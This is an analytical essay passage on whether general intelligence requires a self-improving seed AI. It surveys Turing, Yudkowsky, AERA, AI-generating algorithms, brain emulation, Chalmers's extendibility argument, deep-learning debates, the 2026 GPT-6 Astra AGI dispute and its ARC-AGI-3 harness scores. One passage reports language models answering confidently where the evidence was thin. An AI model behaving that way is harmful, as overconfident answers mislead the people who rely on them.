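In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) estimated that about sixty people could finish an intelligent program in fifty years if none of their work was thrown away. He based this on his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people working every day would write about 1.1 billion digits in fifty years. Hall takes the total as a billion bits and thinks it is probably too low, though with modern programming tools he doesn't find the estimate of labour far-fetched.

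Turing estimated the job at three thousand years of one person's work, which a large software company gets through in a year. He concluded only that a faster method seemed desirable, not that the job was impossible.

Turing's faster method was to program a child's mind and then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that programmers could write the mechanism fairly easily. He assumed that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child. Hall estimates that work at some fraction of one adult's time for twenty years, or less than 1% of the effort of writing the adult mind directly. He adds that an adult can still learn, draw inferences and form new concepts, so anyone who wrote an adult mind by hand would have to program those abilities anyway, and might as well program them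 first and let the machine learn the rest. In Hall's view, AI researchers had spent half a century doing the opposite, and by 2007 they were close to producing a mind with everything except the ability to learn and grow.

The child machine isn't a seed AI, however. A child who learns French doesn't redesign the part of the brain that learns languages. Turing noticed that a learning machine seems paradoxical, because its rules should describe what it will do whatever happens to it, which makes it hard to see how they could change. He answered that the machine changes only lesser rules, while the rules that govern its learning stay fixed, and he suggested a comparison with the Constitution of the United States. In Yudkowsky's later terms, this is weak self-improvement.

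### "Why build a seed AI?"

In 1998, Yudkowsky was defending seed AI on a mailing list when Billy Brown asked why anyone should build one. Brown thought the project was extremely dangerous and required merely human designers to solve the problem of sentience. He proposed instead a powerful tool with similar abilities, which would have a single goal and stop running after achieving it. The tool would lack full self-awareness, and it could write and modify other programs but not its own code while running. Brown conceded that it would improve more slowly than a seed AI, but he expected programmers to finish it much sooner.

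Even if Brown was right about the tool, it would be a counterexample to the necessity claim only if it became generally intelligent before anybody used it to write better AIs. Brown wanted to use it for that, and if each tool writes a better tool, that is still recursive self-improvement.

Yudkowsky replied that a designer could probably separate intelligence from consciousness, but not from self-observation. The parts of a mind have to work together, and if one part can think about a second while the second thinks about the first, it's hard to deny that something is thinking about itself. A machine also has to learn from its own choices. A chess program that loses after moving its rook might attribute the loss to the move or to the way it chose the move. Yudkowsky considered EURISKO the closest existing system to what Brown wanted, and he thought it would collapse without its ability to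 watch and improve itself.

This is a better argument than the one from labour, because if intelligence partly consists of self-observation, a team of any size has to include it. But self-observation doesn't have to go as far as self-redesign. A chess program can use a fixed rule to adjust how it chooses moves without ever changing the rule. EURISKO is also a poor test case, since Lenat built it around heuristics that modify heuristics. If it stopped working without them, that wouldn't prove that general intelligence needs self-modification.

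### "The Plan to Singularity"

Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, set out how to get from the software of the day to a machine more intelligent than any human. He wanted to finish by 2010, preferably by 2005, because he feared that nanotechnology weapons would otherwise come first. The machine would start as a seed AI, "initially dumber than human", and redesign itself until it passed the human level.

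In the plan, Yudkowsky stated the first premise strongly. He rejected the idea that a few simple principles and a lot of hardware would be enough. He thought a true mind was too complex for any one project with realistic funding, and that a team working alone would spend everything it had on a few simple algorithms and rudimentary tools.

Yudkowsky's remedy for the complexity, though, was to involve thousands of people, whose work would eventually produce a seed AI. The core software would be open source, so volunteers could help write and test it. An industry would grow around it, because AI that helped programmers find bugs would save companies money, and they would pay for further improvements. The plan started with Flare, a programming language meant to make programs easier for software to analyse, and Aicore, a general framework into which developers could plug modules for chess, stock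 control or share prices. A compiler that could optimise its own source code would come later, and the seed AI, called Elisson, would come last. Yudkowsky wrote that every earlier stage existed to create the largest possible base of support for Elisson.

Yudkowsky also wrote that "Non-seed AI is considerably easier than seed AI", which is a surprising view for someone who defended the necessity claim. He meant that the designers of a non-seed AI can take shortcuts by giving it knowledge it has no way of learning and parts it can't understand or modify. The first version of Aicore would use these shortcuts, although it would adjust its own heuristics about as much as EURISKO did, which fits what he had told Brown.

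A defender can fairly reply that a system that is easier to build isn't necessarily general. Yudkowsky didn't expect the first Aicore to be intelligent. He thought that even a much later version, which could improve its own code, might be capable of all kinds of programming tricks but unable to do scientific research or discuss philosophy. He wrote that self-modification was necessary but not sufficient at that stage.

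But Yudkowsky meant necessary for the Singularity, the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. In his 1999 message about the origin of the term, he said that the whole point of seed AI was to attain transhuman intelligence, and that human-level AI was hardly a goal. He hoped there was very little chance of ending up with a machine merely equivalent to a human, because he expected a self-modifying AI to be improving so fast when it reached that level that it would go straight past. If self-improvement is the only way to get beyond the human level, it doesn't follow that it is the only way to reach that level.

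He came closer to the second premise in a note he added to the plan after the Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000. He wrote that a better understanding of seed AI might allow a private team to build one with fewer resources than he had thought, so the open-source project and the industry might be unnecessary. He was now relying on self-improvement for some of the work he had previously given to other programmers. But this is an argument about resources, and by 2002 he was putting more emphasis on how much intelligence a seed must have at the start.

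### Systems that construct themselves

Kristinn Thórisson, an AI researcher at Reykjavik University, and his collaborators have argued for something much closer to the necessity claim. In *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013), Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues argue that engineers can build a good control system when they know in advance what environment it will face and how it should do its job, but a general machine will meet tasks and environments that nobody has described to it. They conclude that writing all of such a machine's knowledge by hand is beyond standard software engineering, so the machine has to start from a small seed of code and build most of itself.

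They argue that the path to AGI requires a machine with, "at a minimum", three properties. It must add and remove its own components as it runs. Its behaviour must come from its own operation and goals, so that outsiders can instruct it but not control it directly. And it must be able to analyse and rewrite its own structure.

Their design, AERA, stores its knowledge as many small models. Each model links one pattern of events to another that should follow from it. For example, if a hand holding a cube moves, the cube should move too. AERA predicts the second pattern when it detects the first, and adopts the first as a subgoal when the second is a goal.

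AERA writes a new model when a prediction fails or when it unexpectedly achieves a goal, and it searches recent events for a possible cause. New models start with low reliability and have little influence until their predictions come true, and AERA deletes those that perform badly. It tries changes out and keeps those that work, unlike Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which must prove that a change is useful before making it.

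The team built a system called S1 on this design and tested it by having it watch two people in a simulated video conference and then take the place of either one. Its seed contained a few basic commands such as "grab" and "point at", some categories of sensory data, a few initial models, and goals such as getting the interviewer to say "thank you". In the first experiment, one person told the other to pick up coloured blocks and put them somewhere else. S1 watched for about two and a half minutes (about 17 turns of conversation) and then played both roles without a mistake.

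The second experiment was an interview about recycling with a vocabulary of 100 words, and S1 was given no grammar. It watched for about 20 hours, or roughly 8,000 turns, and again made no mistakes afterwards. It had also seen an interviewer interrupt when time was running out. S1 had never seen anyone give unusually long answers to the first questions, but when a person later did, it predicted that the interview would run over, so it interrupted.

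This is impressive for so small a seed, but it's far from general intelligence. The people S1 watched were not a varied sample (in the first experiment they were two of its developers), and the speech recogniser made so many errors that the team limited it to the 100 permitted words. S1 learned only when something unexpected happened, and it had difficulty with causes it couldn't observe directly.

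The harder interview also took 480 times as much observation as the easier one. Nivel and colleagues attribute this to the much larger number of possible sentences, but real conversation has far more. They say the work is too recent to support a claim that the method scales. This matters because the main objection to programming machines by hand is that it doesn't scale.

It's also debatable how much S1 improved *itself*. AERA's executive, the program that runs the models and supplies the templates for building new ones, stays the same. The designers also prevented S1 from changing its motivations, which is one reason they call the self-improvement "bounded". S1 could model and control its own operation, but the experiments didn't use this ability. Better models directed its attention to more useful events, so learning did help it learn, but writing also helps people learn without changing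 their brains. By Yudkowsky's distinction, S1 was mostly a weakly self-improving system. It showed that a fixed procedure written by people can build up knowledge that nobody wrote, which counts against the second premise.

### AI-generating algorithms

Jeff Clune's 2019 paper on AI-generating algorithms starts from a related observation, that in machine learning, learned solutions eventually replace hand-designed ones. In the usual approach, which Clune calls manual, researchers look for the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and assume that somebody will later work out how to combine them. He proposes an algorithm that would do the whole job automatically, searching for good network architectures and learning algorithms and generating the environments in which the resulting systems train.

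This goes further than AERA, because the machine also works out the learning algorithm. But people could write the outer search and leave it unchanged throughout, so the process would still have a constant improver. If the systems it produced took over the search, the process would become strongly self-improving, but the proposal doesn't depend on this.

Clune doesn't claim that his approach is necessary either. He thinks it may be the fastest, but says that either it or the manual approach could produce general AI first. He recommends more investment in his own approach mainly because most of the field is committed to the manual one.

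### What a fixed learning program can supply

The first premise has held up well. Nobody has written a general mind line by line, and few people now try. The second premise is much weaker, because a program can learn what people can't write by hand, and it can do this without ever improving its learning method.

Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT, a public program for training small language models, illustrates how much smaller a training program can be than the model it trains. Its two main files, which define the model and the training loop, have about 300 lines each. At 40 characters a line and 8 bits a character, that is about 192,000 bits. The program can train a version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with 124 million parameters, or weights. At 16 bits each, the parameters come to about 2 billion bits.

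So the result is about ten thousand times as large as the program that produced it, and nearly twice Turing's estimate for a whole mind. At Turing's rate of a thousand digits a day, one person could have written the program in a little over six months.

The comparison is somewhat too favorable to the program, which relies on much larger software libraries that took other people years to write. Many of the bits in the parameters are also redundant, and this model is nowhere near human level, so two billion bits of parameters aren't equivalent to two billion bits of Turing's careful code. But the libraries mostly do arithmetic and contain no rules of English grammar, which the model learns from its training text. People wrote that text too, but for one another, and nobody had to turn it into a design for a mind. The training rule that extracts the grammar doesn't change during training.

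The two premises rely on different meanings of "design," which can refer to everything inside a finished mind, including all it has learned, or only to the machinery that does the learning. People can't write the whole contents of a mind by hand, but a fixed learning program can fill in most of them. The argument works only if human programmers can't write the learning machinery either, and nobody discussed so far has shown that they can't.

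A defender could argue from the human genome that the machinery might be far larger than Turing hoped, since Yudkowsky's figure of 750 megabytes is 6 billion bits, over five times Turing's total. But that figure is only an upper limit, because the same DNA also specifies the rest of the body. And if the machinery were too large for people to write, they might not be able to write a seed either.

### The reply from continual learning

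Defenders of the necessity claim have a better reply, based on continued learning. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, though its owners may give it notes or a long record of the conversation. A person in a new job, by contrast, gets better at it for years. If general intelligence includes the ability to keep learning, a training program that runs once and stops can't produce it, however many parameters it sets.

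The first half of this has serious support. The zeros that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-5 for long-term memory storage reflect the same weakness. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two prominent reinforcement learning researchers, wrote in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that current systems mostly work in short episodes and carry little or no information from one to the next. They wrote that future agents should instead learn from long, continuous streams of their own experience.

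Even if a machine must learn throughout its working life to be general, it doesn't follow that general intelligence requires self-improvement, because a system can keep learning without changing its learning rule. AERA learns continuously, but its executive never changes. AIXI and human beings also keep learning without redesigning themselves, and human beings are the standard for general intelligence.

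Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, makes the same distinction. He classes lifelong learning and "learning to learn" as ordinary or weak self-improvement, and expects returns from this to diminish quickly once the system has found the easy gains. He reserves "recursive self-improvement" for software that could replace its original algorithm with a completely different one, several times over, and he knew of no working example when he wrote.

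The reply from continual learning therefore changes the meaning of "self-improvement". If the term covers any system that keeps learning, then general intelligence may well require self-improvement, but so does ordinary competence in animals such as dogs. Seed AI originally interested people because of the prospect that a general machine could design a better one, and this kind of self-improvement gives no reason to expect that.

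One could defend the original claim by arguing that every fixed learning rule gets stuck below the human level, so a machine must eventually replace its own. That claim really is about self-redesign, and Yampolskiy's diminishing returns make it somewhat plausible. But it needs evidence about all the learning rules people might write, not just those that have fallen short so far. Human learning shows that a fixed rule can reach that level, unless brains do something that no human-written program could. And if today's rules do get stuck, people can replace them with better ones, as they have several times already, without the machine improving itself.

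### Does anyone hold the strict claim?

None of the writers whose arguments support the necessity claim clearly says that every other route will fail. Turing wanted a quicker method. Yudkowsky wanted a machine far beyond human ability and thought that AI without a seed was easier to build. Yampolskiy reports that early computer scientists often looked forward to self-improving systems as an "easier pathway" to true AI, which implies that harder ones exist. LessWrong's entry on seed AI contrasts it with most other approaches to AGI, which aim to build a mind with human-equivalent intelligence directly.

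Nivel and colleagues come closest to claiming that general intelligence requires self-improvement, because they list the ability to rewrite one's own structure among the minimum requirements for AGI. Read literally, this means AGI is impossible without that ability. But the system they built and tested rewrites itself only by adding and deleting small models under a fixed executive, and they describe their results as initial evidence for their method, not as proof that every other method will fail.

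AI may help build the first general intelligence even if general intelligence doesn't have to be reached through self-improvement. Anthropic's Claude already writes or co-writes most of the company's code, so AI systems will probably have helped to build any general machine that appears from now on. Yampolskiy allows for "indirect" recursive improvement, in which people and AI programs develop better AI together, but he adds that "we can't really talk about self-improvement" while the scientists themselves stay the same. Even if this does count as self-improvement, it wouldn't show that self-improvement was necessary. Architects now design nearly all large buildings on computers, though people built cathedrals without them, and engineers could likewise use AI tools without needing them.

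## Routes to general intelligence without a seed

The claim that general intelligence requires a seed AI is false if people can reach a general machine by even one other route, and writers have proposed several. Checking each route means asking what makes the improvements and whether its own earlier work makes it better at making them.

### Evolution

Evolution improves organisms through mutation and selection, which worked on the first apes in much the same way as on the first nervous systems. A more intelligent ape doesn't design its offspring, and its mutations are no better directed than any other ape's. The process is a little like recursion only in that each generation produces the next. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, allows that evolution might be an indirect case of less intelligent systems creating more intelligent ones, but reserves "creation" for something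 more direct.

Chalmers argues from evolution that people can build human-level AI. Evolution produced human intelligence without intelligence or foresight, so people, who have both, should be able to produce it much faster. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) separates two versions of the argument. In the first, evolution's success suggests that designs for intelligence aren't very hard to find, so engineers will probably find one by some method. In the second, engineers repeat evolution's search by running evolutionary programs on very fast computers.

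The version of the evolutionary argument about difficulty depends on how good engineers are at finding designs, and evolution provides no evidence about that. Shulman and Bostrom point out that anyone confident enough in AI researchers wouldn't need the argument, because they would expect researchers to solve even problems that blind evolution couldn't.

The version about repeating the search has a cost that one can estimate. The world contains about 10^19 insects. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, that makes 10^24 neurons, and Shulman and Bostrom add a factor of ten for all other animals. To simulate a billion years of this in one year, a computer must run a billion times faster than life. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second, so the total is

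10^25 neurons × 10^9 × 10^3 = 10^37 operations per second.

Nobody knows how much detail the simulation would need, so they give a range from 10^31 to 10^44. The fastest computer of the time managed 10^16. Computers were gaining a factor of ten about every 6.7 years, and a century at that rate would bring them to roughly 10^31, the very bottom of the range. (Multiplying out the cheapest neuron models they mention gives a bottom nearer 10^34, so even a century is probably optimistic.)

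Engineers could be far more efficient than nature, however. Much of natural selection went into things like keeping immune systems ahead of parasites, and mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring. Engineers could select for intelligence directly and test it in simple artificial worlds. Shulman and Bostrom can't say whether this would reduce the computation required by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Repeating evolution might need a reduction of as many as 30, so nobody knows whether it is a practical route.

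Both versions also face an objection from observer selection. Even if intelligence arose on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, anyone wondering how hard that was would live on a planet where it happened, so the fact that it arose here doesn't show that it was easy.

How serious this problem is depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. The Self-Indication Assumption favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. Observers are far more common if intelligence evolves easily, so this assumption overwhelmingly favours easy evolution, even before considering any evidence from evolutionary history. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people find this objectionable. Under the main alternative, the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were randomly selected from the observers who actually exist. All of them will find that intelligence evolved on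 their planet, whether it was easy or hard, so that fact alone is not evidence either way, and you have to look at the details of evolutionary history.

Octopuses, crows and elephants all became fairly intelligent, and their last common ancestor was something like a flatworm. Evolving that much intelligence seems to be easy once nervous systems exist, though the step from there to humans may have required luck. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evolutionary record is still consistent with intelligence being extremely hard to evolve, but that it rules out many particular versions of this hypothesis and so should make us somewhat more confident that human-level AI is feasible.

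These objections weaken only the step from what evolution did to what programmers can do. However lucky evolution was, it didn't use a seed.

### Brain emulation

A brain emulation is a computer simulation detailed enough to behave roughly as the original brain would. Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that the emulation would be a human-level AI. On this route, engineers only copy a brain that evolution has already improved, so no program improves itself at any stage.

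Philosophers have attacked each of these steps. Roger Penrose and J. R. Lucas argued that no computer program can match human thought. Chalmers replies that if the brain relies on some non-computational physical process, engineers could build a machine that relies on it too. John Searle and Ned Block argued that a system could behave just as we do and still lack a mind. They may be right, but a forecaster can measure intelligence by behaviour and leave the question open. A non-physical mind that acted on the brain would be a real obstacle, because engineers might have no way to copy it. Chalmers, who has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness, doesn't think there is much evidence for such a mind.

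Emulation would also get round the barrier to human design that Yudkowsky allowed for, because nobody would have to design anything.

Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, and Chalmers wrote in 2010 that most neuroscientists seemed to find popular predictions of when it would happen too optimistic. So far, emulation is only a possible counterexample to the necessity claim.

### Extendible methods

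If one of these routes produces a general machine without a seed, that machine might then become a seed itself. Chalmers's idea of an extendible method is useful for considering whether it would. A method of producing intelligence is extendible if people can easily improve the method to get more intelligent systems.

Some methods of creating human-level intelligence aren't extendible, meaning that improving the method wouldn't produce greater intelligence. Biological reproduction is one, since parents who got better at reproducing wouldn't have more intelligent children. Brain emulation has the same limit, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain isn't more intelligent. Ordinary programming, machine learning and artificial evolution are extendible, because programmers can nearly always improve a program, and they could improve a learning or evolutionary algorithm and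 run it again for longer.

Chalmers calls a machine at human level "AI" and one more intelligent than any human "AI+". He argues that any AI will come from an extendible method, that people will soon be able to extend that method, and that they will then have AI+. The last two steps more or less follow from the definition of "extendible", so the argument depends on the first. He defends it by arguing that even a non-extendible method would help people find an extendible one. For instance, emulated scientists running at high speed might discover how to build something better than an emulation.

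An opponent can answer that human intelligence is at or near the maximum, or that it is the most humans can create. Chalmers finds neither very plausible, because either would be quite a coincidence.

In this argument, people do the extending, so a company could go from AI to AI+ by improving its training method, without any machine improving itself. Self-improvement enters only at the next stage, where Chalmers argues that a machine more intelligent than its designers could design a better machine than they could, and so on up to superintelligence. That stage requires what he calls a proportionality thesis, the claim that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He admits that it might fail. If a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, even an endless series of successors would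 gain only about 21% in total over the starting level.

Extendibility is therefore a property of the method, not the machine. A general machine produced by an extendible method is good evidence that people could soon build a better one. The machine becomes part of a recursive process only if it can extend the method itself and someone lets it. Even then, it wouldn't be a seed AI by Yudkowsky's 2002 definition, because nobody designed it for that purpose, but this distinction would matter little for forecasting.

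### The deep-learning debate

Large neural networks are the route that companies are taking. Researchers write a training algorithm that adjusts the network's weights but not itself, as with the learning programs discussed earlier. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, became superhuman at chess and Go by playing against itself. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, observes that it did so within a fixed framework that humans had designed. Researchers make the improvements between one model and the next by changing the network's design, the data or the algorithm.

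According to LessWrong's account of recursive self-improvement, any sufficiently intelligent AI could improve itself, but this would be harder for neural networks than for purpose-built seeds. This is presumably because a network can't read and rewrite its weights as it could source code.

Some contributors to the forum have gone further and argued that recursive self-improvement hardly matters in deep learning. Others reply that it is a mistake to treat the weights as source code. In their view, the weights are more like compiled code, which a computer runs but people don't read, and the source code is the training program, the network design and the choice of data. A capable model could work on all of these. It could also write itself better tools without changing its weights.

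The sceptics reply that better training code would gain little, and that each attempt is expensive because it means training a successor. One participant priced a run at more than $2 million and guessed that finding a good design would take several thousand runs, or at least several billion dollars in total. Companies can now raise that much. Nvidia alone put $30 billion into OpenAI in February 2026, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). But the largest runs have also grown. OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs to train GPT-6 Astra.

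The sceptics seem to be wrong that a network couldn't help improve its successors. Researchers have extended the method many times by changing readable code and data, and if a model could do their work, it could extend the method too. The cost of training is a much better argument, but it concerns how fast the improvement could happen. A program that rewrites itself and resumes the same afternoon would be very different from a network whose successor must first be trained in a data centre.

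Klainerman, a mathematician at Princeton, accepts that AI can improve particular components under human direction, but considers this radically different from a self-sustaining process. He compares creating such a process to attempts to create life from ordinary chemicals. Chemists have made many of the pieces, but reactions that work separately can fail when other compounds are present, and nobody has got the pieces to sustain one another. He expects major improvements in AI to come from humans for the foreseeable future.

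This is a fair warning against adding up separate successes and calling the total an intelligence explosion. The comparison applies less well to whether any recursion occurs, because a cell has to sustain itself without help, while an AI company can keep its human researchers. Models could do a growing share of the work while people do whatever the models can't.

### The 2026 dispute over GPT-6 Astra

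If neural networks have already reached general intelligence, the claim that general intelligence requires a seed has an actual counterexample, not just a possible one. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. Earlier in the year, R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quoted him as putting progress toward AGI at "70 to 80%".

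Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, was blunter, writing on X three days after the launch that AGI had arrived. Fortune (2026) reported that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to announce it. Huang plainly did, since OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips, but that doesn't make him wrong. The bigger problem is that he gave no definition and no further evidence, as Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) points out, so there is little to check. Earlier in the year, he had told an interviewer that AGI already existed, by which he meant an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. R&D World reported that he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

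The consultancy Forrester also says that AGI has arrived, but with less enthusiasm. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses critics of changing their criteria for AGI. For example, Marcus helped develop Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI but later relied on a list of ten tasks from a bet, several of which Forrester thinks describe superintelligence.

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, which he wrote on launch day and marked as very tentative, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive and apparently a genuine advance. He had campaigned for years for systems that build symbolic models of the world, and Astra seemed to do that. But he thought the key question was how robust this ability was, which nobody outside OpenAI could say. He expected Astra to perform best where a computer can check the answer and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. As far as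 he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks in the bet he made with Miles Brundage at the end of 2024.

In February 2026, Marcus had already argued against an earlier announcement of AGI, an essay in *Nature* by Chen and colleagues that counted success on the Turing test as evidence that AGI was here. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, argues that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In a comparison they describe, people and language models judging the reliability of news sources often reached the same verdict, but where the evidence was thin, people tended to hold back and the models tended to answer confidently. This is a good reason to distrust a test based only on verdicts, but a weaker reason to ignore behaviour altogether, because the overconfidence is itself behaviour that a better test would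 catch.

Independent measurements of Astra are also mixed. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored 61 on the general index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did worse than Sol on a test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations, the kind of work the economic definition of AGI covers.

### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

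Much of the excitement came from ARC-AGI-3, and Astra's two scores on it come from different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that controls what it sees, remembers and can use. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal set-up, and between moves the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results on games that aren't public, at different settings for how much the model reasons:

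| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The reasoning setting barely affects the score with the adapter, but it has a large effect with the standard harness, where, oddly, no reasoning scores higher than a little. Live Science lists as a discrepancy the 98.6% in a draft of OpenAI's announcement and the 99.9% in the published version, but these could be the scores at the maximum and high settings.

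The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, both on the standard harness. Some outlets compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, a mistake The Next Web admits making in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Limited memory had also held Sol back. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* described a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. When OpenAI let Sol retain its reasoning and compress its history, Sol finished all six levels.

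Astra also learned the games quickly. With the adapter, at the maximum setting, it used fewer moves on 96% of levels than the median for people who finished the level. ARC Prize had calculated those medians by testing about 500 members of the public. It nonetheless wrote of Astra, "we are not claiming that it is AGI." When it launched the benchmark, it had said that a top score wouldn't prove AGI. It also thinks that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, which Astra didn't do.

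Arguably, the adapter is the fairer test, since people don't forget their reasoning between moves. Either way, the gap has nothing to do with self-improvement, because engineers wrote the adapter and the model's weights were the same in both runs. Astra came closest to self-improvement in a third set-up that let it run code, where it wrote its own tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding paths, then added others for combat and for predicting patrols. These programs made it better at the maze but didn't change the model itself.

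### What present models imply for the necessity claim

A general model is a counterexample to the necessity claim only if people built it without recursive self-improvement, so its date matters. AI wrote little of the laboratories' code until early 2025, so it's reasonable to credit earlier models to human researchers using fixed algorithms. Astra is harder to classify because AI was writing much of the industry's code by 2026. According to Axios, OpenAI also told reporters that Astra was its first model to be trained with other models playing a significant role in supervision.

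GPT-4, from 2023, counts as general intelligence by a low standard. By that standard, the claim that general intelligence requires a seed AI is false. A defender can reasonably reply that nobody meant so low a standard, but the claim then covers only general intelligence at about human level.

If instead Astra is general and the early models weren't, general intelligence arrived only after AI had started helping to build AI. This timing fits the necessity claim, but it fits the alternative equally well, since a field that was improving anyway would also have produced its best model last. For Astra to support the necessity claim, a defender would have to show that people couldn't have written the code and supervised the training themselves, even slowly. If people could have, Astra supports only the weaker claim that AI help makes building AI faster.

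If Marcus is right that no present model is general, then present models don't refute the claim that human-level general intelligence requires a seed AI, but their failure doesn't support it either. The failure would look the same whether networks lack something that only a self-improving system could find or an idea that some researcher will have next year.

It may also be too late for a clean test, because people will argue about how much AI contributed to any general machine that appears from now on. A laboratory could run such a test by building a general machine without help from AI, but it would have to give up its fastest way of writing code, and no company has a commercial reason to try.

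## Does self-improvement need general intelligence first?

The prerequisite claim, which reverses the order of the necessity claim, is that self-improvement achieves little until engineers have built a machine with some general intelligence. If this is right, nobody can avoid the hard part of AI by writing a small program and leaving it to improve itself.

### The case for building intelligence first

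Yudkowsky had spent years promoting seed AI, but Part III of his 2002 paper makes the fullest case that self-improvement needs general intelligence first. He expected recursive self-improvement to follow once a working seed existed, and warned that it was "not a cheap way to achieve AI". Part II, which takes up most of the paper, describes the general intelligence he thought a seed would need. Part III assumes some success in building it.

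His reason is that a designer has to understand a system on several levels at once. A bicycle designer starts with the idea of good transport and works down through fast propulsion, pushing on the ground, and a wheel to spokes and tyres. He calls this understanding "holonic", because each part is also a whole with parts of its own. A self-improving AI has to connect its intelligence to its code in the same way, and a weak AI can do this only for small pieces of itself. At first it will have to work on pieces whose success is easy to measure, and programmers will have to supply the measure.

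The paper describes two thresholds. A seed AI begins to benefit from its design once it has "some degree of available intelligence", but true recursive self-improvement appears only after it has significant general intelligence and a significant understanding of its own design. Between the two thresholds, the AI helps with its own development while the programmers do most of the work. Yudkowsky thought that even a rather stupid AI could be useful at this stage, because computers don't get bored with fiddly details as people do.

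He also didn't think an AI had to match humans in general before it could beat them at programming. Humans have no sense organ for code, so he compared a human programmer to a blind painter. Programmers could give an AI something like sight for code, and it might then program better than people while remaining well below them overall. Language models have similarly become good at programming while still failing at tasks that look easier, although they learned by training on text and not through the specially designed sense he had in mind.

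Near the end of the paper, Yudkowsky says general intelligence is a necessary prerequisite only as part of what he believed was the best strategy. But "in theory, general cognition might not be required", he adds, because evolution managed without it. This possibility disturbed him because he couldn't think of a way to give such a mindless system human morals.

The evolution example is weaker than he makes it sound. By his own account, evolution never became more intelligent, so the example shows only that a mindless process can eventually produce a mind. It doesn't show that such a process can keep getting better at improving itself.

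### Yudkowsky's stages, and where 2026 systems stand

Yudkowsky described a seed AI's development using separate sets of stages, which he called epochs. An AI could be at one stage in its understanding of code and at another in how much it contributes to its own development.

| Stage | Understanding of code | Self-improvement | Division of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changes code but not the algorithm, like an optimizing compiler | Applies fixed routines until they find nothing more | Contributes no more than a compiler |
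| 2 | Changes algorithms to suit simple ideas of what the code is for | Searches for improvements, but each costs far more than the last | Improves a handful of components |
| 3 | Connects measures of usefulness to particular algorithms, so it can invent and test new ones | Nearly always has small improvements available, but only programmers open up new kinds | Does a significant part of the work, while programmers supply nearly all the creativity |
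| 4 | Connects intelligence as a whole to its own code, and can add a new process that contributes to it | Sometimes becomes intelligent enough to find new kinds of improvement | Makes the same kinds of improvement as the programmers, who are still better at it |

The best systems of 2026 appear to be at stage 3 in understanding code. His example of stage 2 was knowing what two versions of a simple data structure have in common. He said this was beyond the AI of 2002, but present models can do it easily. AlphaEvolve, as Klainerman describes it, comes close to the definition of stage 3 because it proposes and tests changes to algorithms, including some used to train the language model it runs on.

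No system has clearly reached stage 4 in understanding code, because nobody can trace a neural network's intelligence through its billions of weights. Researchers have still improved neural networks for years by trying changes and measuring the results. So Yudkowsky probably overestimated how much understanding self-improvement requires, since a system can make up for some of the understanding it lacks by running enough experiments.

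The division of work also looks like stage 3. AI already writes or co-writes most of Anthropic's code, and it helped supervise the training of GPT-6 Astra. An AI can be at stage 3 if it has taken over a significant portion of the programmers' work, even if it doesn't have the important ideas. Counting lines of code can't show who had those ideas.

It is harder to judge whether any system has reached stage 4 of self-improvement, where a system's changes to itself make new kinds of change possible. Klainerman doubts that present methods can reach it, because they improve a score that people supply, and he asks what score anyone could have used to discover calculus or quantum mechanics. That is a good question, but it doesn't prove that optimisation can't produce new concepts, since evolution optimised only for reproduction and still produced the people who discovered calculus.

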